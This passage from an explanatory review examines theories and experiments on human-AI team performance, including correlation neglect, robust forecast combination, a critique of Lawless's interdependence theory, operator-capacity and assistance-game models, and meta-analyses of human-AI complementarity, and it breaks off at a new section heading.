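In both studies a computer combined the person's answer with the machine's, which the person never saw. The results show that there was useful information to combine, but an inspector who looks at the machine's answer and then makes up her own mind may not make use of it.

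### Talking until they agree

A person and a machine could instead tell each other what they think, revise their views and repeat until they agree. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's probability for an event, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such people can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities in turn and updating after each announcement.

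Such an exchange would have solved the problem with the 340 boxes. Suppose the inspector puts the chance that a box is defective at 80%, the machine puts it at 40%, and both have the table. The machine has narrowed the box down to the 30 sound ones and the 20 defective ones that the inspector would rate at 100%. Since she said 80%, it must be one of the sound ones. The inspector can reason in the same way from the machine's 40%, so after one exchange both estimates are 0%.

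This still requires joint knowledge, because the machine could draw its conclusion only by knowing what the inspector says about each kind of box. A real inspector and machine would have to learn this from experience, and an inspector who just moves her estimate halfway towards the machine's has not learned it.

An inspector and a machine can agree without having shared everything they know. Suppose a box has two seals and is defective if exactly one is broken. The inspector sees only the first seal and the machine only the second, and each seal is independently broken half the time. Both put the chance of a defect at 50%, so they agree at once. If they had described the seals instead of exchanging probabilities, they would have known whether the box was defective.

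### Counting the same evidence twice

People who combine their own view with a machine's may not notice how much the two rely on the same information. A valuer might look up recent sales on a street, then ask an AI what a house there is worth and take its similar answer as confirmation, without realising that the AI used the same sales. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much accuracy a valuer loses by ignoring the overlap between their own information and an AI's. In the model, the valuer and the AI each average a set of equally useful clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the valuer already has. The valuer knows how good each average is but treats the two as independent.

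The model measures a source's quality by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. In the example, general knowledge of house prices has a precision of 1, the valuer's clues add another 1, and the overlap is 60%. The figures below are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Precision of the AI | Valuer alone | AI alone | Valuer who double-counts, with the AI | Valuer who allows for overlap, with the AI |
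|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A weak AI makes the double-counting valuer's judgments slightly worse, because it adds little new information and leads her to put too much weight on what she already knew. If the AI is as good as she is, they do better together than either does alone. If the AI improves further, it does better alone than with her.

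When the overlap is below 50%, adding even a weak AI improves on the valuer alone. When it is above 75% in this example, the owner should always use the better of the two alone rather than the team. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly the same as an AI gets better, as long as it keeps drawing on the same pool of information. New sensors or new kinds of data could change the overlap.

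Amin and colleagues describe automation as ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people keep making this mistake. That conclusion depends mostly on the second condition. In the last column, a valuer who allows for the overlap always does at least as well as the AI, although her contribution is tiny by the bottom row. People neglected correlation in earlier experiments, but Amin and colleagues did not test their thresholds on anyone.

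Their remedies follow from the model. Developers could train an AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know, and could design interfaces that separate new evidence from evidence the user has already seen. If a valuation listed the sales it was based on, the valuer could at least exclude the ones she had already counted.

### When nobody knows how good the machine is

Even a person who reasons perfectly may not know how accurate a new AI is at her task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who asks a language model to predict experimental results. She can collect hundreds of predictions in an afternoon and compare them with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out which are right.

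They ask when she can use the AI in a way that guarantees she will do at least as well as she would alone, however good or bad the AI is within the range she considers possible. They call this complementarity, but it is augmentation in the sense used here, because they compare the team only with the human.

The method first removes the part of the AI's prediction that the scientist could have guessed from her own. If she tends to predict large effects when the AI does, only the AI's departure from that pattern is new information. She then adjusts her prediction by a small multiple of that departure, small enough to be safe even if the AI is as inaccurate as she fears.

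This works if the AI's predictions have at least some known minimum connection to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, she can still benefit if

γ < δ × *s*.

Here δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth that she considers possible, γ is the largest possible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and *s* is the share of the variation in her own predictions that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and 40% of her variation is noise, γ must be below 0.2. If she is more accurate and only 10% is noise, γ must be below 0.05. A good forecaster can therefore safely use an AI only if its errors are almost unrelated to her own.

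Without the uncertainty, the condition is much weaker. A scientist who knows exactly how the predictions relate to the truth can benefit from any new information that has some connection to the truth.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between the errors of people and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.216 for predictions about 43 social science experiments and 0.963 for questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasts about real events. They also tried prompts that told the model, for example, to be contrarian or to correct likely human errors. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the experiments turned a positive correlation into a negative one, of −0.338. With that prompt, the robust method had an average squared error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for recalibrated human predictions alone.

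The figure of 0.963 should be read with caution because it is a correlation between the sizes of errors, not between right and wrong answers. When an event either happens or doesn't, two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, because they make the same error on every question. The human forecasts also had an average squared error of 0.514 before recalibration. Answering 50% to every question would give at most 0.25, so the forecasts or outcomes may have been miscoded.

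### Is there a point beyond which combining cannot help?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make a more sweeping claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*. They say that once the error correlation between a human and an AI passes a threshold, no rule that uses their answers and confidence can beat the better of them. They put the threshold at about the judges' accuracy when the two are equally accurate and not far above chance. For example, they say that two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time probably cannot gain from any such rule if their error correlation is 0.80.

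Their own model does not support this. It uses the same bell curves as signal detection theory and converts each judge's private score into a confidence with an invertible formula, so anyone who has both confidences can recover both scores and combine them optimally. For two judges with equal sensitivity *d*, the optimal combination has a sensitivity of *d* × √(2 / (1 + *r*)), which is greater than *d* whenever the noise correlation *r* is below 1.

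To check the radiologists, we convert error correlation into noise correlation. Two radiologists with an error correlation of 0.80 are both wrong on 21.25% of scans and disagree on 7.5%. If their noise follows a joint bell curve, the noise correlation must be about 0.956. We calculated the other rows the same way.

| Error correlation | Noise correlation | Best joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.0% |
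| 0.40 | 0.62 | 77.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.956 | 75.2% |

So the two radiologists can gain, but only about 24 correct answers in 10,000. Their gain shrinks steadily as the correlation rises and disappears only when their scores are identical. If the judges are unequal, the gain is zero at one noise correlation, as in the inspector's table, and positive at correlations below or above it.

The outline of the proof shows where the argument goes wrong. Always following one of two equally accurate judges gets half of their disagreements right, so a team gains if it picks the right judge in more than half of them. Guo, Wu and Yiu correctly argue that this share falls towards one half as the correlation approaches 1, but it is still above one half at a correlation of 0.80.

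Some of their other formulas fail simple checks too. One gives the largest gain available to two judges with independent errors as

(1 − *a*) × Φ( *d* / √2 ),

where *a* is the accuracy of two equal judges. If both of them decide by tossing coins, *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 0, so the gain is 0.25. Two people tossing coins would then be right 75% of the time. The impossibility theorem also puts every rule strictly below the better judge once the correlation is over the threshold, although always following that judge is itself a rule.

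Guo, Wu and Yiu's data fit a gradual decline in the gain at least as well as a threshold. They analysed 4,000 pairs of people and programs, using the noisy pictures from Steyvers and colleagues' study. The 2,153 pairs below their threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average. The 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. This interval is compatible with no gain and with the small gain that the formula predicts.

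Their practical advice to look for partners who make different mistakes is still sound. At very high correlations, small errors in the weights can also eliminate the benefit. Suppose one of the two radiologists is actually right 75.8% of the time instead of 75%, and the noise correlation is still 0.956. Weighting them equally would then give 75.6% accuracy, slightly less than following the better one. A hospital could reasonably decide that a second opinion from such a similar colleague is not worth paying for, but that would be a judgement about costs and data, because a gain is still mathematically possible.

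## Is there a general theory of how whole human-machine teams perform?

A hospital can use the formula for two judges to estimate how much a second radiologist would add, but not to plan an emergency department, where people and machines also divide the work, hand it over and interrupt each other. A general theory would have to cover all of this. It would predict how well a team will perform from properties of the members, the task and the organisation that can be measured beforehand.

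The predictions would also have to hold in new settings. Suppose a mountain rescue service is choosing between two operators with six drones and three operators with four. It knows how often the drones miss a person, how fast operators check pictures, how large the search area is and who may call off a search. With a general theory, the service could estimate, before buying anything, how many hikers each team would find. A formula fitted to last year's searches might be accurate only for the team that carried them out.

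The National Academies committee concluded in 2022 that nobody had a model of how whole human-AI teams perform. Researchers had described what matters in these teams but had not built computational models or even quantified how much each factor matters. The committee asked for models that account for situation awareness, trust, and the biases of both people and AI, and that predict performance in both routine work and failures, including events unlike anything in the AI's training data. Designers could then use the models to compare possible teams, a use the National Academies summary describes as "predictive within the design trade space".

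The committee also wrote that a team's performance is "not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". So nobody can predict it by adding up the members' scores, but it may still be predictable. For example, the best joint accuracy of two judges can be calculated from their sensitivities and the correlation between their noise. A general theory would require finding many more quantities that, like this correlation, describe the team rather than any one member.

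### Lawless's interdependence theory

William Lawless, who works in mathematics and psychology at Paine College in Georgia, has spent more than 15 years on a theory meant to cover any team of people, machines or both. He and his colleagues called it "high-risk research" in *A Physics of Interdependence for Human-robot-machine Organizations* (2009). Lawless borrows ideas from quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things such as electrons, and calls the theory "quantum-like".

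His *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* (2025) starts from the idea that a team has limited energy, which it can spend on holding itself together or on its work. A team's structure includes its members' roles, skills and communication. If the members fit together badly, the structure produces more entropy, a measure of disorder or uncertainty. Lawless calls this structural entropy production, or SEP. He describes performance by another quantity, maximum entropy production, or MEP, and connects the two by

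ΔSEP × ΔMEP ≥ 1,

where Δ means the uncertainty in each quantity.

Lawless models this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the narrower the range of a particle's possible positions, the wider the range of its possible momenta must be. He argues that the members of a great team fit together so well that they "squeeze" the uncertainty in the team's structure towards zero, leaving more energy for performance. His examples include the Hungarian football team of 1950–56, whose ordinary players, he says, beat more talented opponents.

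The equation does not imply that a team gets more done when it spends less effort on quarrels, though this is plausible. Lawless treats maximum uncertainty in performance as if it were maximum performance. Suppose one factory makes 150 boxes every day, and another makes none on half its days and 200 on the rest. The second factory's output is far more uncertain, but it makes fewer boxes. The equation also allows both uncertainties to be large, so a disorganised team with erratic results satisfies it easily.

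Physicists derive Heisenberg's principle from how quantum mechanics represents position and momentum. Lawless has no comparable description of structure and performance from which to derive his version. *"Squeezing" Quantum-like Interdependence Outweighs AI Risks* (Lawless, 2026), a review that had not been peer reviewed, instead assumes that the two are related in this way and replaces the 1 with an unspecified constant.

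He also uses entropy to describe what an observer can learn about a team. Two independent coins have one bit of entropy each and two bits together. If the coins always match, the pair has only one bit, because seeing one coin reveals the other. The entropy of two ordinary objects together can't be lower than that of either one, but a pair of entangled quantum particles can have zero entropy even when each particle's state is completely uncertain.

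Lawless claims that the entropy of a perfect team's structure also falls to zero. He says the members' "degrees of freedom" fall to one as they become a unit, and the logarithm of one is zero. He doesn't explain how to count a team's degrees of freedom. In an ordinary team, zero joint entropy would mean that every member was perfectly predictable. To show anything quantum-like, he would have to find a team with less entropy than one of its members, and he reports no such measurement.

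He repeatedly cites the committee's sentence about individual performances as evidence that information disappears when people interact. But the committee was describing what a team is, not reporting an experiment in which someone had tried and failed to separate the members' contributions.

### Redundancy and team size

The theory's most practical claim is that a team should have the fewest members that can do its job. Lawless (2017) tested this in *The Physics of Teams* by treating oil companies as teams, then extended the test to national militaries. He found more redundancy, meaning unneeded staff, under authoritarian governments, and linked it to corruption. For example, he reports in the 2026 review that Exxon, with 61,000 employees, produced about as much oil as the Chinese company Sinopec did with 374,791.

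Those figures are weak evidence about teams, because companies may hire more people where wages are lower, and a state-owned company may hire partly to provide jobs. A count of employees also does not measure how much they depend on one another.

Lawless (2020) reported another test in *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)*, using five American oil companies from a *Wall Street Journal* chart. He compared the fall in each company's share price since January with its fall on one day of the March 2020 oil shock, adjusting for revenue per employee. The fit had an R² of 0.97. But the fall since January included that day's fall, so the two would probably have been related even if staffing had made no difference.

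Redundancy can also be useful. In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022), Lawless himself notes that Uber increased its risk by disconnecting the car's redundant safety systems before the fatal crash in Arizona. The theory offers no way to distinguish a backup from a useless extra member before something fails.

The later versions add that a team already working at its best can gain power only by adding a member. In support, Lawless cites research by Jonathon Cummings in which larger interdependent science teams, of up to 13 people, were more productive. Together, the claims about size mean that another member helps if the team needs one and otherwise gets in the way. This is sensible, but the rescue service couldn't use it to decide whether to hire a third operator. The 2026 formula for a team's power also contains a factor for the team's circumstances,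 including cultural resistance and political interference, but Lawless says the factor's value is unknown.

### Did the theory predict anything in advance?

Lawless wrote in September 2025 that two predictions from his uncertainty equation match the literature. One is that the best teams reveal little about their structure, which he matches to the committee's 2022 sentence. The other is that adding a member raises productivity, which he matches to Cummings's 2015 work. Both sources were already in print, so neither match shows that the theory can predict a result that isn't already known.

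Many of his other tests compare countries. In the 2025 article, he calculated how far freer countries outscored less free ones on five measures, including income per person and corruption. He then compared the scores with estimated ratios of soldiers killed in two wars. The average score, 5.68, was close to his estimate of about 5.2 Russian deaths for each Ukrainian one. The sum of the scores, 28.39, fell within his range of 21 to 43 Hamas deaths for each Israeli one. Nothing in the theory explains why the average should apply to one war and the sum to the other. In the 2026 review, he gives both ratios as about 10 to 1.

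*Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams* (2026) extends the uncertainty equation to time and energy, so that if a team reduces the uncertainty in its time, the uncertainty in its energy must grow. Lawless tested this mainly on the world's ten largest economies, using the average number of days needed to start a business and the energy used per person. Both were significantly related to income per person but not to each other, which is the relationship the hypothesis concerns. He also used averages, although the equation is about uncertainties.

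He takes the failure of roughly half of company mergers as a sign that interactions between organisations are random, but a 50% failure rate doesn't show that, because the failures could still be predictable. If half of a factory's boxes were defective, an inspector might still be able to tell which ones.

*Interdependence Exposes the Limits of Classical Team Science* (Lawless, 2025) comes closer to testing how a group's organisation affects its results by comparing two citizens' boards that advise on cleaning up American nuclear waste. It reports that the Savannah River Site, whose board decides by majority vote, had closed eight of its 51 tanks of highly radioactive waste, while Hanford, whose board seeks consensus, had closed none of its 177. This fits Lawless's view that open disagreement leads to better decisions than seeking consensus. But the sites may differ in many ways besides how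 their boards decide, and the boards only give advice.

The theory seems hard to falsify. Lawless found that more educated countries in the Middle East and North Africa produced more patents, but classroom education made no difference to how well fighter pilots performed in air combat. He counts both results as support, the second because he considers thinking and physical action "orthogonal", or unrelated. The 2026 review also describes vulnerability inconsistently, predicting that a vulnerable team's performance entropy will rise but later saying that it falls.

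None of the results listed in that review come from experiments with human-machine teams. Several come from other researchers, such as Cummings, who were not testing Lawless's equations. There are no agreed units or instruments for measuring SEP and MEP, so another laboratory could not repeat a measurement of them.

### Can methods built on individuals capture a team?

Lawless would reply that these are the wrong standards. He argues that social scientists collect data as if each person were independent of the others, and that some deliberately remove the statistical effects of interdependence. In 2017 he compared this to removing quantum effects to study the atom. He also likens such data to the frames of a film, which give an illusion of movement but can't recreate the event. In a restaurant, the cook, the waiter and the cashier do such different jobs that data from each would reveal little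 about how they work together.

He is right that testing the cook, the waiter and the cashier separately would miss much of what makes a good restaurant, but researchers can also study whole teams. They could randomly assign 60 restaurants to two ways of passing orders to the kitchen and count the mistakes in each. The restaurants would be independent of one another even though the people inside them were not. Researchers can also measure dependence directly, as with the noise correlation between two judges. An engineer can calculate a ball's speed from the frames of a film even though the frames are not independent, since each closely resembles the one before.

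Lawless's own tests treat countries and companies as separate data points. If that method can't capture interdependence, his evidence has the same problem.

Researchers could make part of the theory testable by choosing a measure of team structure before seeing any results. For example, they could record who messages whom in 60 drone-rescue teams during training and calculate the entropy of those patterns. If the theory is right, teams with lower entropy should find more hikers in later searches, even after allowing for each member's skill, and teams with too many members should do worse. Such a result would be useful whether or not anything about it was quantum-like.

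Interdependence can also change during the work. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) finds that research in this tradition relies on fixed boundaries between tasks and does not deal well with such changes.

### When both members miss

Engineers do have formulas for narrower questions about teams. One concerns how often a person and a machine both miss something. Suppose an airport scanner marks bags that may contain a weapon, and a screener looks at every bag. Then

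*P*(both miss) = *P*(machine misses) × *P*(human misses, given that the machine missed).

If the scanner misses 10% of weapons and the screener misses 20% of those, 2% get past both.

The 20% is easy to get wrong. The airport may know that its screeners miss 20% of weapons when they work without a scanner, but they may miss more of the weapons that the scanner also misses. Those weapons may be harder for people to see, and screeners may search less carefully when the scanner gives no alarm, as seemed to happen with mammograms that an AI had failed to flag. If screeners miss 50% of weapons when there is no alarm, then 5% of weapons get past both.

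The team also fails if the scanner marks a weapon and the screener dismisses the alert. If one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon and the scanner marks 5% of harmless bags, fewer than 2% of its alerts are genuine, so screeners may get used to dismissing them. If they dismiss one genuine alert in ten, the team misses another 9% of weapons, for a total of 14%. If they dismiss one in six, the team misses 20%, as many as the screener would miss alone.

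The formula for joint misses is a rule of probability, so it holds for every team. To make predictions with it, the airport has to know how often people miss a weapon when the scanner has missed it. Testing people and the scanner separately won't show this. The airport could measure it by adding test bags with weapons that it knows the scanner misses.

### How many machines can one person run?

Roboticists, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed a formula for this in the early 2000s. It uses two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it going again. The number of machines she can run is

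neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose each drone in the search for the missing hiker can fly usefully for 60 seconds before it needs its operator, who then spends 15 seconds on it. While it flies alone, she has time for four others, so she can run 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 drones. If the designers double the neglect time or halve the interaction time, she can run nine.

Five is an upper limit, because it leaves her no spare time and assumes that the drones need her one after another. If all five need help at once, the last waits a minute. She may also need time to remember what each drone was doing, and if that adds 5 seconds to every interaction, her limit falls to four. In a storm, the neglect time might fall to 30 seconds, and even without the extra 5 seconds she could then run only three. A service that plans for the average day may therefore have too few operators in a storm.

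The formula doesn't show whether a fifth drone is worth adding, since the extra drone might search ground the others have already covered. The result also depends on what counts as "acceptable" work. A stricter standard shortens the neglect time, so the same operator can run fewer drones.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Both formulas assume that the goal is known. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2016, in a model researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal, updates these by Bayes' rule as it watches the person, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

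Suppose a household robot finds a pile of papers and estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants them thrown away. Throwing them away is worth 10 points if the owner wants that and −20 if not. Leaving them alone is worth 0.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Throws the papers away | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Leaves them | 0 |
| Asks, and the owner answers correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

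Write *u* for the value of the action to the owner. Asking is never worse than deciding alone if it costs nothing and the owner makes no mistakes, because

E[ max(*u*, 0) ] ≥ max( E[*u*], 0 ).

If the owner answers wrongly 20% of the time, asking is still worth 3.2 points. But if the robot is also 98% sure the papers are rubbish, throwing them away is worth 9.4 points and asking only about 7.8, so the robot acts without asking.

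The owner's best behaviour also depends on the robot. She might file a bank statement first, even if another paper is closer, because this shows the robot what she wants to keep. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the pair can do worse when the person does what would be best if she were working alone. The model therefore describes one kind of interdependence with ordinary mathematics.

Its predictions depend on the machine having the right list of possible goals and a reasonable model of how people act on them. If the true goal isn't on the list, the machine may become confident in a wrong one. The amount of computation needed also grows quickly as tasks get larger. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues reported in 2025 that an assistant trained this way reduced the number of actions people needed to build structures in Minecraft. This is encouraging, but Minecraft has clear rules and mistakes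 in it do little harm.

### How the theories compare

A rescue service can't simply combine these theories into a general one, because each holds constant something that another part of the work may change. The capacity formula gives the operator a limit of five drones but doesn't account for how many hikers she misses. The reliability formula uses a fixed miss rate, although her rate probably rises when she watches five drones instead of two. A general theory would have to predict that rise and how it depends on her trust in the drones and on how well they infer what she wants. The table lists the formal theories of steering, trust, judgement and teamwork.

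| Theory | Inputs | Prediction | Tests | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover model | Vehicle's response, operator's delay and strength of correction | Stability and tracking error | Many laboratory experiments | Continuous correction of a visible error |
| Trautman's interacting trajectories | Models of the user, machine and surroundings, and how closely they must agree | Most probable joint path | Small wheelchair studies with mixed results | Shared steering |
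| Bayesian trust model | First impressions, successes and failures | How trust changes | 39 people with simulated drones | Repeated work with one machine |
| Planning with trust | Estimated trust, chance of intervention, value of outcomes | Best actions for the robot | 201 people in simulation, 20 with a real robot | Tasks in which a person may step in |
| Signal detection | Both sensitivities and the noise correlation | Best possible joint accuracy | Related models tested on noisy pictures | Yes-or-no judgements with combined scores |
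| No-free-lunch theorem | Each judge's calibrated probabilities | Limits on any fixed rule for combining them | Mathematical proof | Yes-or-no judgements |
| Error rates by region | Each member's error rate on each kind of case | Whether the team can beat both members | Proof under stated assumptions | Cases that fall into known kinds |
| Agreement theorem | Shared starting assumptions and known probabilities | Judges can't knowingly disagree | Mathematical proof | Perfectly rational judges |
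| Overlap model | Quality of both sources and their shared information | When double-counting harms the team | Thresholds untested on people | Numerical estimates |
| Robust combination | Limits on the AI's accuracy and on shared errors | A safe adjustment to the human's prediction | Forecasts of 43 experiments | AI of uncertain accuracy |
| Correlation threshold | Accuracies and error correlation | A point beyond which combining can't help | Its own model contradicts it | Two judges who report confidence |
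| Lawless's interdependence theory | Structural and performance entropy, with no agreed measure | Better-fitting teams perform better | Comparisons of countries and companies | Claimed for all teams |
| Joint reliability | Machine's miss rate, and the human's when the machine misses | Share of cases that both miss | True by definition, but the inputs need measuring | Detection |
| Operator capacity | Neglect time and interaction time | Greatest number of machines per operator | Simulator studies | One operator with similar machines |
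| Assistance games | Possible goals and a model of the person's choices | When to act, ask or teach | Simulations and a Minecraft study | Helping with an unknown goal |

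## What do experiments show about human-AI performance?

On average, people who work with generative AI do better than people working alone, but the team does worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found this in *AutoAnalysis* by pooling experiments from 420 papers. They used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers, and they plan to update the results as new papers appear.

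### Two meta-analyses

The experiments measured different outcomes, such as accuracy, speed and creative quality. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples.

Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If *g* is 0.53, people with AI average 75.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of those without it. A *g* of −0.35 would put a team 3.5 points below whatever it is compared with.

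An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The results look much alike (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with the human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
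| Team compared with the better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Comparisons with the human alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Comparisons with the better member | 370 | 171 |

So both found augmentation but not complementarity. The shortfall looks larger in 2026, but the confidence intervals overlap a lot and the difference could easily be chance. The earlier data showed a hint of improvement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. The newer experiments do not continue that trend.

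### Who is stronger alone

The 2024 average hides large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Kind of experiment | Team compared with the better member | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

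The result for creative work was significantly better than the result for decisions, but it rests on only 34 comparisons and is compatible with no gain. The difference is much clearer when the comparisons are split by whether the human or the AI performed better alone. When the human was better alone, the team usually outperformed both members.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. That would matter a great deal, because a human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed.

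The AI helped more with the reviews, where people gained 14 points, than with the birds, where they gained nine, so augmentation was greatest where complementarity was hardest to achieve. In the 2026 data, people also gained much more from AI that was better than they were. A company that measures only how much its staff improve with AI could therefore see that gain grow with each new model while the staff fall further behind the model working alone.

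### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the human and the AI both did the whole task, and the human then chose an answer. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the two divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Those teams had larger gains over the human alone (*p* = 0.005) and did better relative to the stronger member (*p* = 0.031). In 2024, the researchers had found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance. The average effect relative to the stronger member was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, was too wide to support any conclusion.

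Dividing the work could plausibly help, since each member can do what it does best and the human has fewer chances to overrule a better answer. But the comparison does not show that dividing the work caused the better results. Nobody randomly assigned the experiments to one arrangement or the other, so those with divided work may have differed in other ways. Participants recruited from online crowdwork sites, for example, gained less from AI than other participants did. If researchers who divided the work also tended to recruit professionals, the professionals could account for some of the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed one characteristic at a time, which cannot separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of who took part.

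They also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. They listed 11 characteristics in 2024. If none of them mattered, 11 independent tests would still have a 29% chance of producing at least one *p*-value of 0.031 or lower. They call these analyses exploratory and ask for controlled experiments. A good experiment would give two groups of similar people the same AI and task, and have only one group divide the work.

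The same caution applies to explanations, which were associated with larger gains over the human alone in 2026 but made no significant difference in 2024. The experiments described earlier did assign explanations at random, and their results were mixed.

### How much weight can the average bear?

The figure of −0.35 comes from 54 experiments and the figure of 0.53 from 451, because the others did not measure the AI alone. The 54 may not be typical, since researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when the task has clear right answers or when they already suspect that the AI is better. Comparing a team with its better member also requires a task that each can do alone. That excludes the drone and operator looking for a hiker, because neither can complete the search without the other, yet this is the kind of work where a team can help most.

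The results also vary widely. The *I*² statistic estimated that about 93% of the variation between results for augmentation, and 94% for complementarity, reflected real differences rather than chance in who took part. An average over such different experiments is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or office. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

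The augmentation figure of 0.53 may be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish small studies only if the results are good. One standard check found no sign of missing studies, but Vaccaro and colleagues say that this does not rule them out.

The AI agents may also have misread some papers. They narrowed 15,495 records to 420 papers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, repeated the checks. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. This is reassuring, but finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in almost 10% of all papers, and the two models could make the same mistakes.

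Comparing the team with its "better" member is also slightly unfair to the team. Researchers don't know which member is really better, so they pick the one with the higher average in the experiment, which may be higher partly through luck. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021), a machine learning paper, gives a short proof that the highest of several averages overestimates the true maximum. The average of the truly best option is correct in the long run, and the highest average is never below it but is sometimes above it.

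If the human and the AI are equally good, and an experiment estimates each one's ability from 50 independent scores, the higher mean score will be too high by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. With 20 scores each, it will be too high by about 0.13. If one member is better by half a standard deviation, the bias with 50 scores almost disappears, because the better member nearly always gets the higher mean score. The bias therefore probably explains only a small part of the −0.35. It matters most when the members are closely matched, as Vaccaro and colleagues found they were in creative work, so it may hide some small gains there.

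*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that no general unbiased estimate of a maximum exists, so researchers can't fully remove the bias. They could use half of the cases to pick the better member and the other half to measure its performance. Luck in the first half would then not inflate the member's measured score, but researchers would sometimes pick the weaker member, which would make the comparison too easy for the team.

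*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and gives another reason why the average may be too pessimistic. It argues that researchers underestimate what teams can achieve because they neglect human learning. An inspector who never finds out in an experiment which boxes she got wrong has little chance to learn when to overrule the machine, but at work she might find out from customers' complaints.

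### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Much of the evidence on generative AI comes from people doing tasks close to their own jobs. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Each spent a day developing a product idea for a real problem in their business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Those with AI also had an hour of training in using it.

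Experts rated the finished proposals without knowing who had used AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher (a rating about 10% higher), and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. Adding AI to a pair raised its score by only 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the AI a "cybernetic teammate" because one person with it did as well as two people without it. A good tool could have the same effect, so the result doesn't settle whether AI should be called a teammate. They also found that AI reduced the differences between professions. Researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas, while commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but the two groups' ideas were about equally technical when they used AI.

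The AI seemed to help people produce good ideas but not choose between them. Participants each wrote down five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Choosing at random would give 20%. People with AI still produced better proposals because their initial ideas were better.

The experiment had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can show augmentation but not complementarity. This is a serious gap because the AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many participants' proposals. Those participants may have improved their proposals by asking good questions and rejecting bad suggestions, or the AI might have done as well without them.

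### A business problem in Argentina

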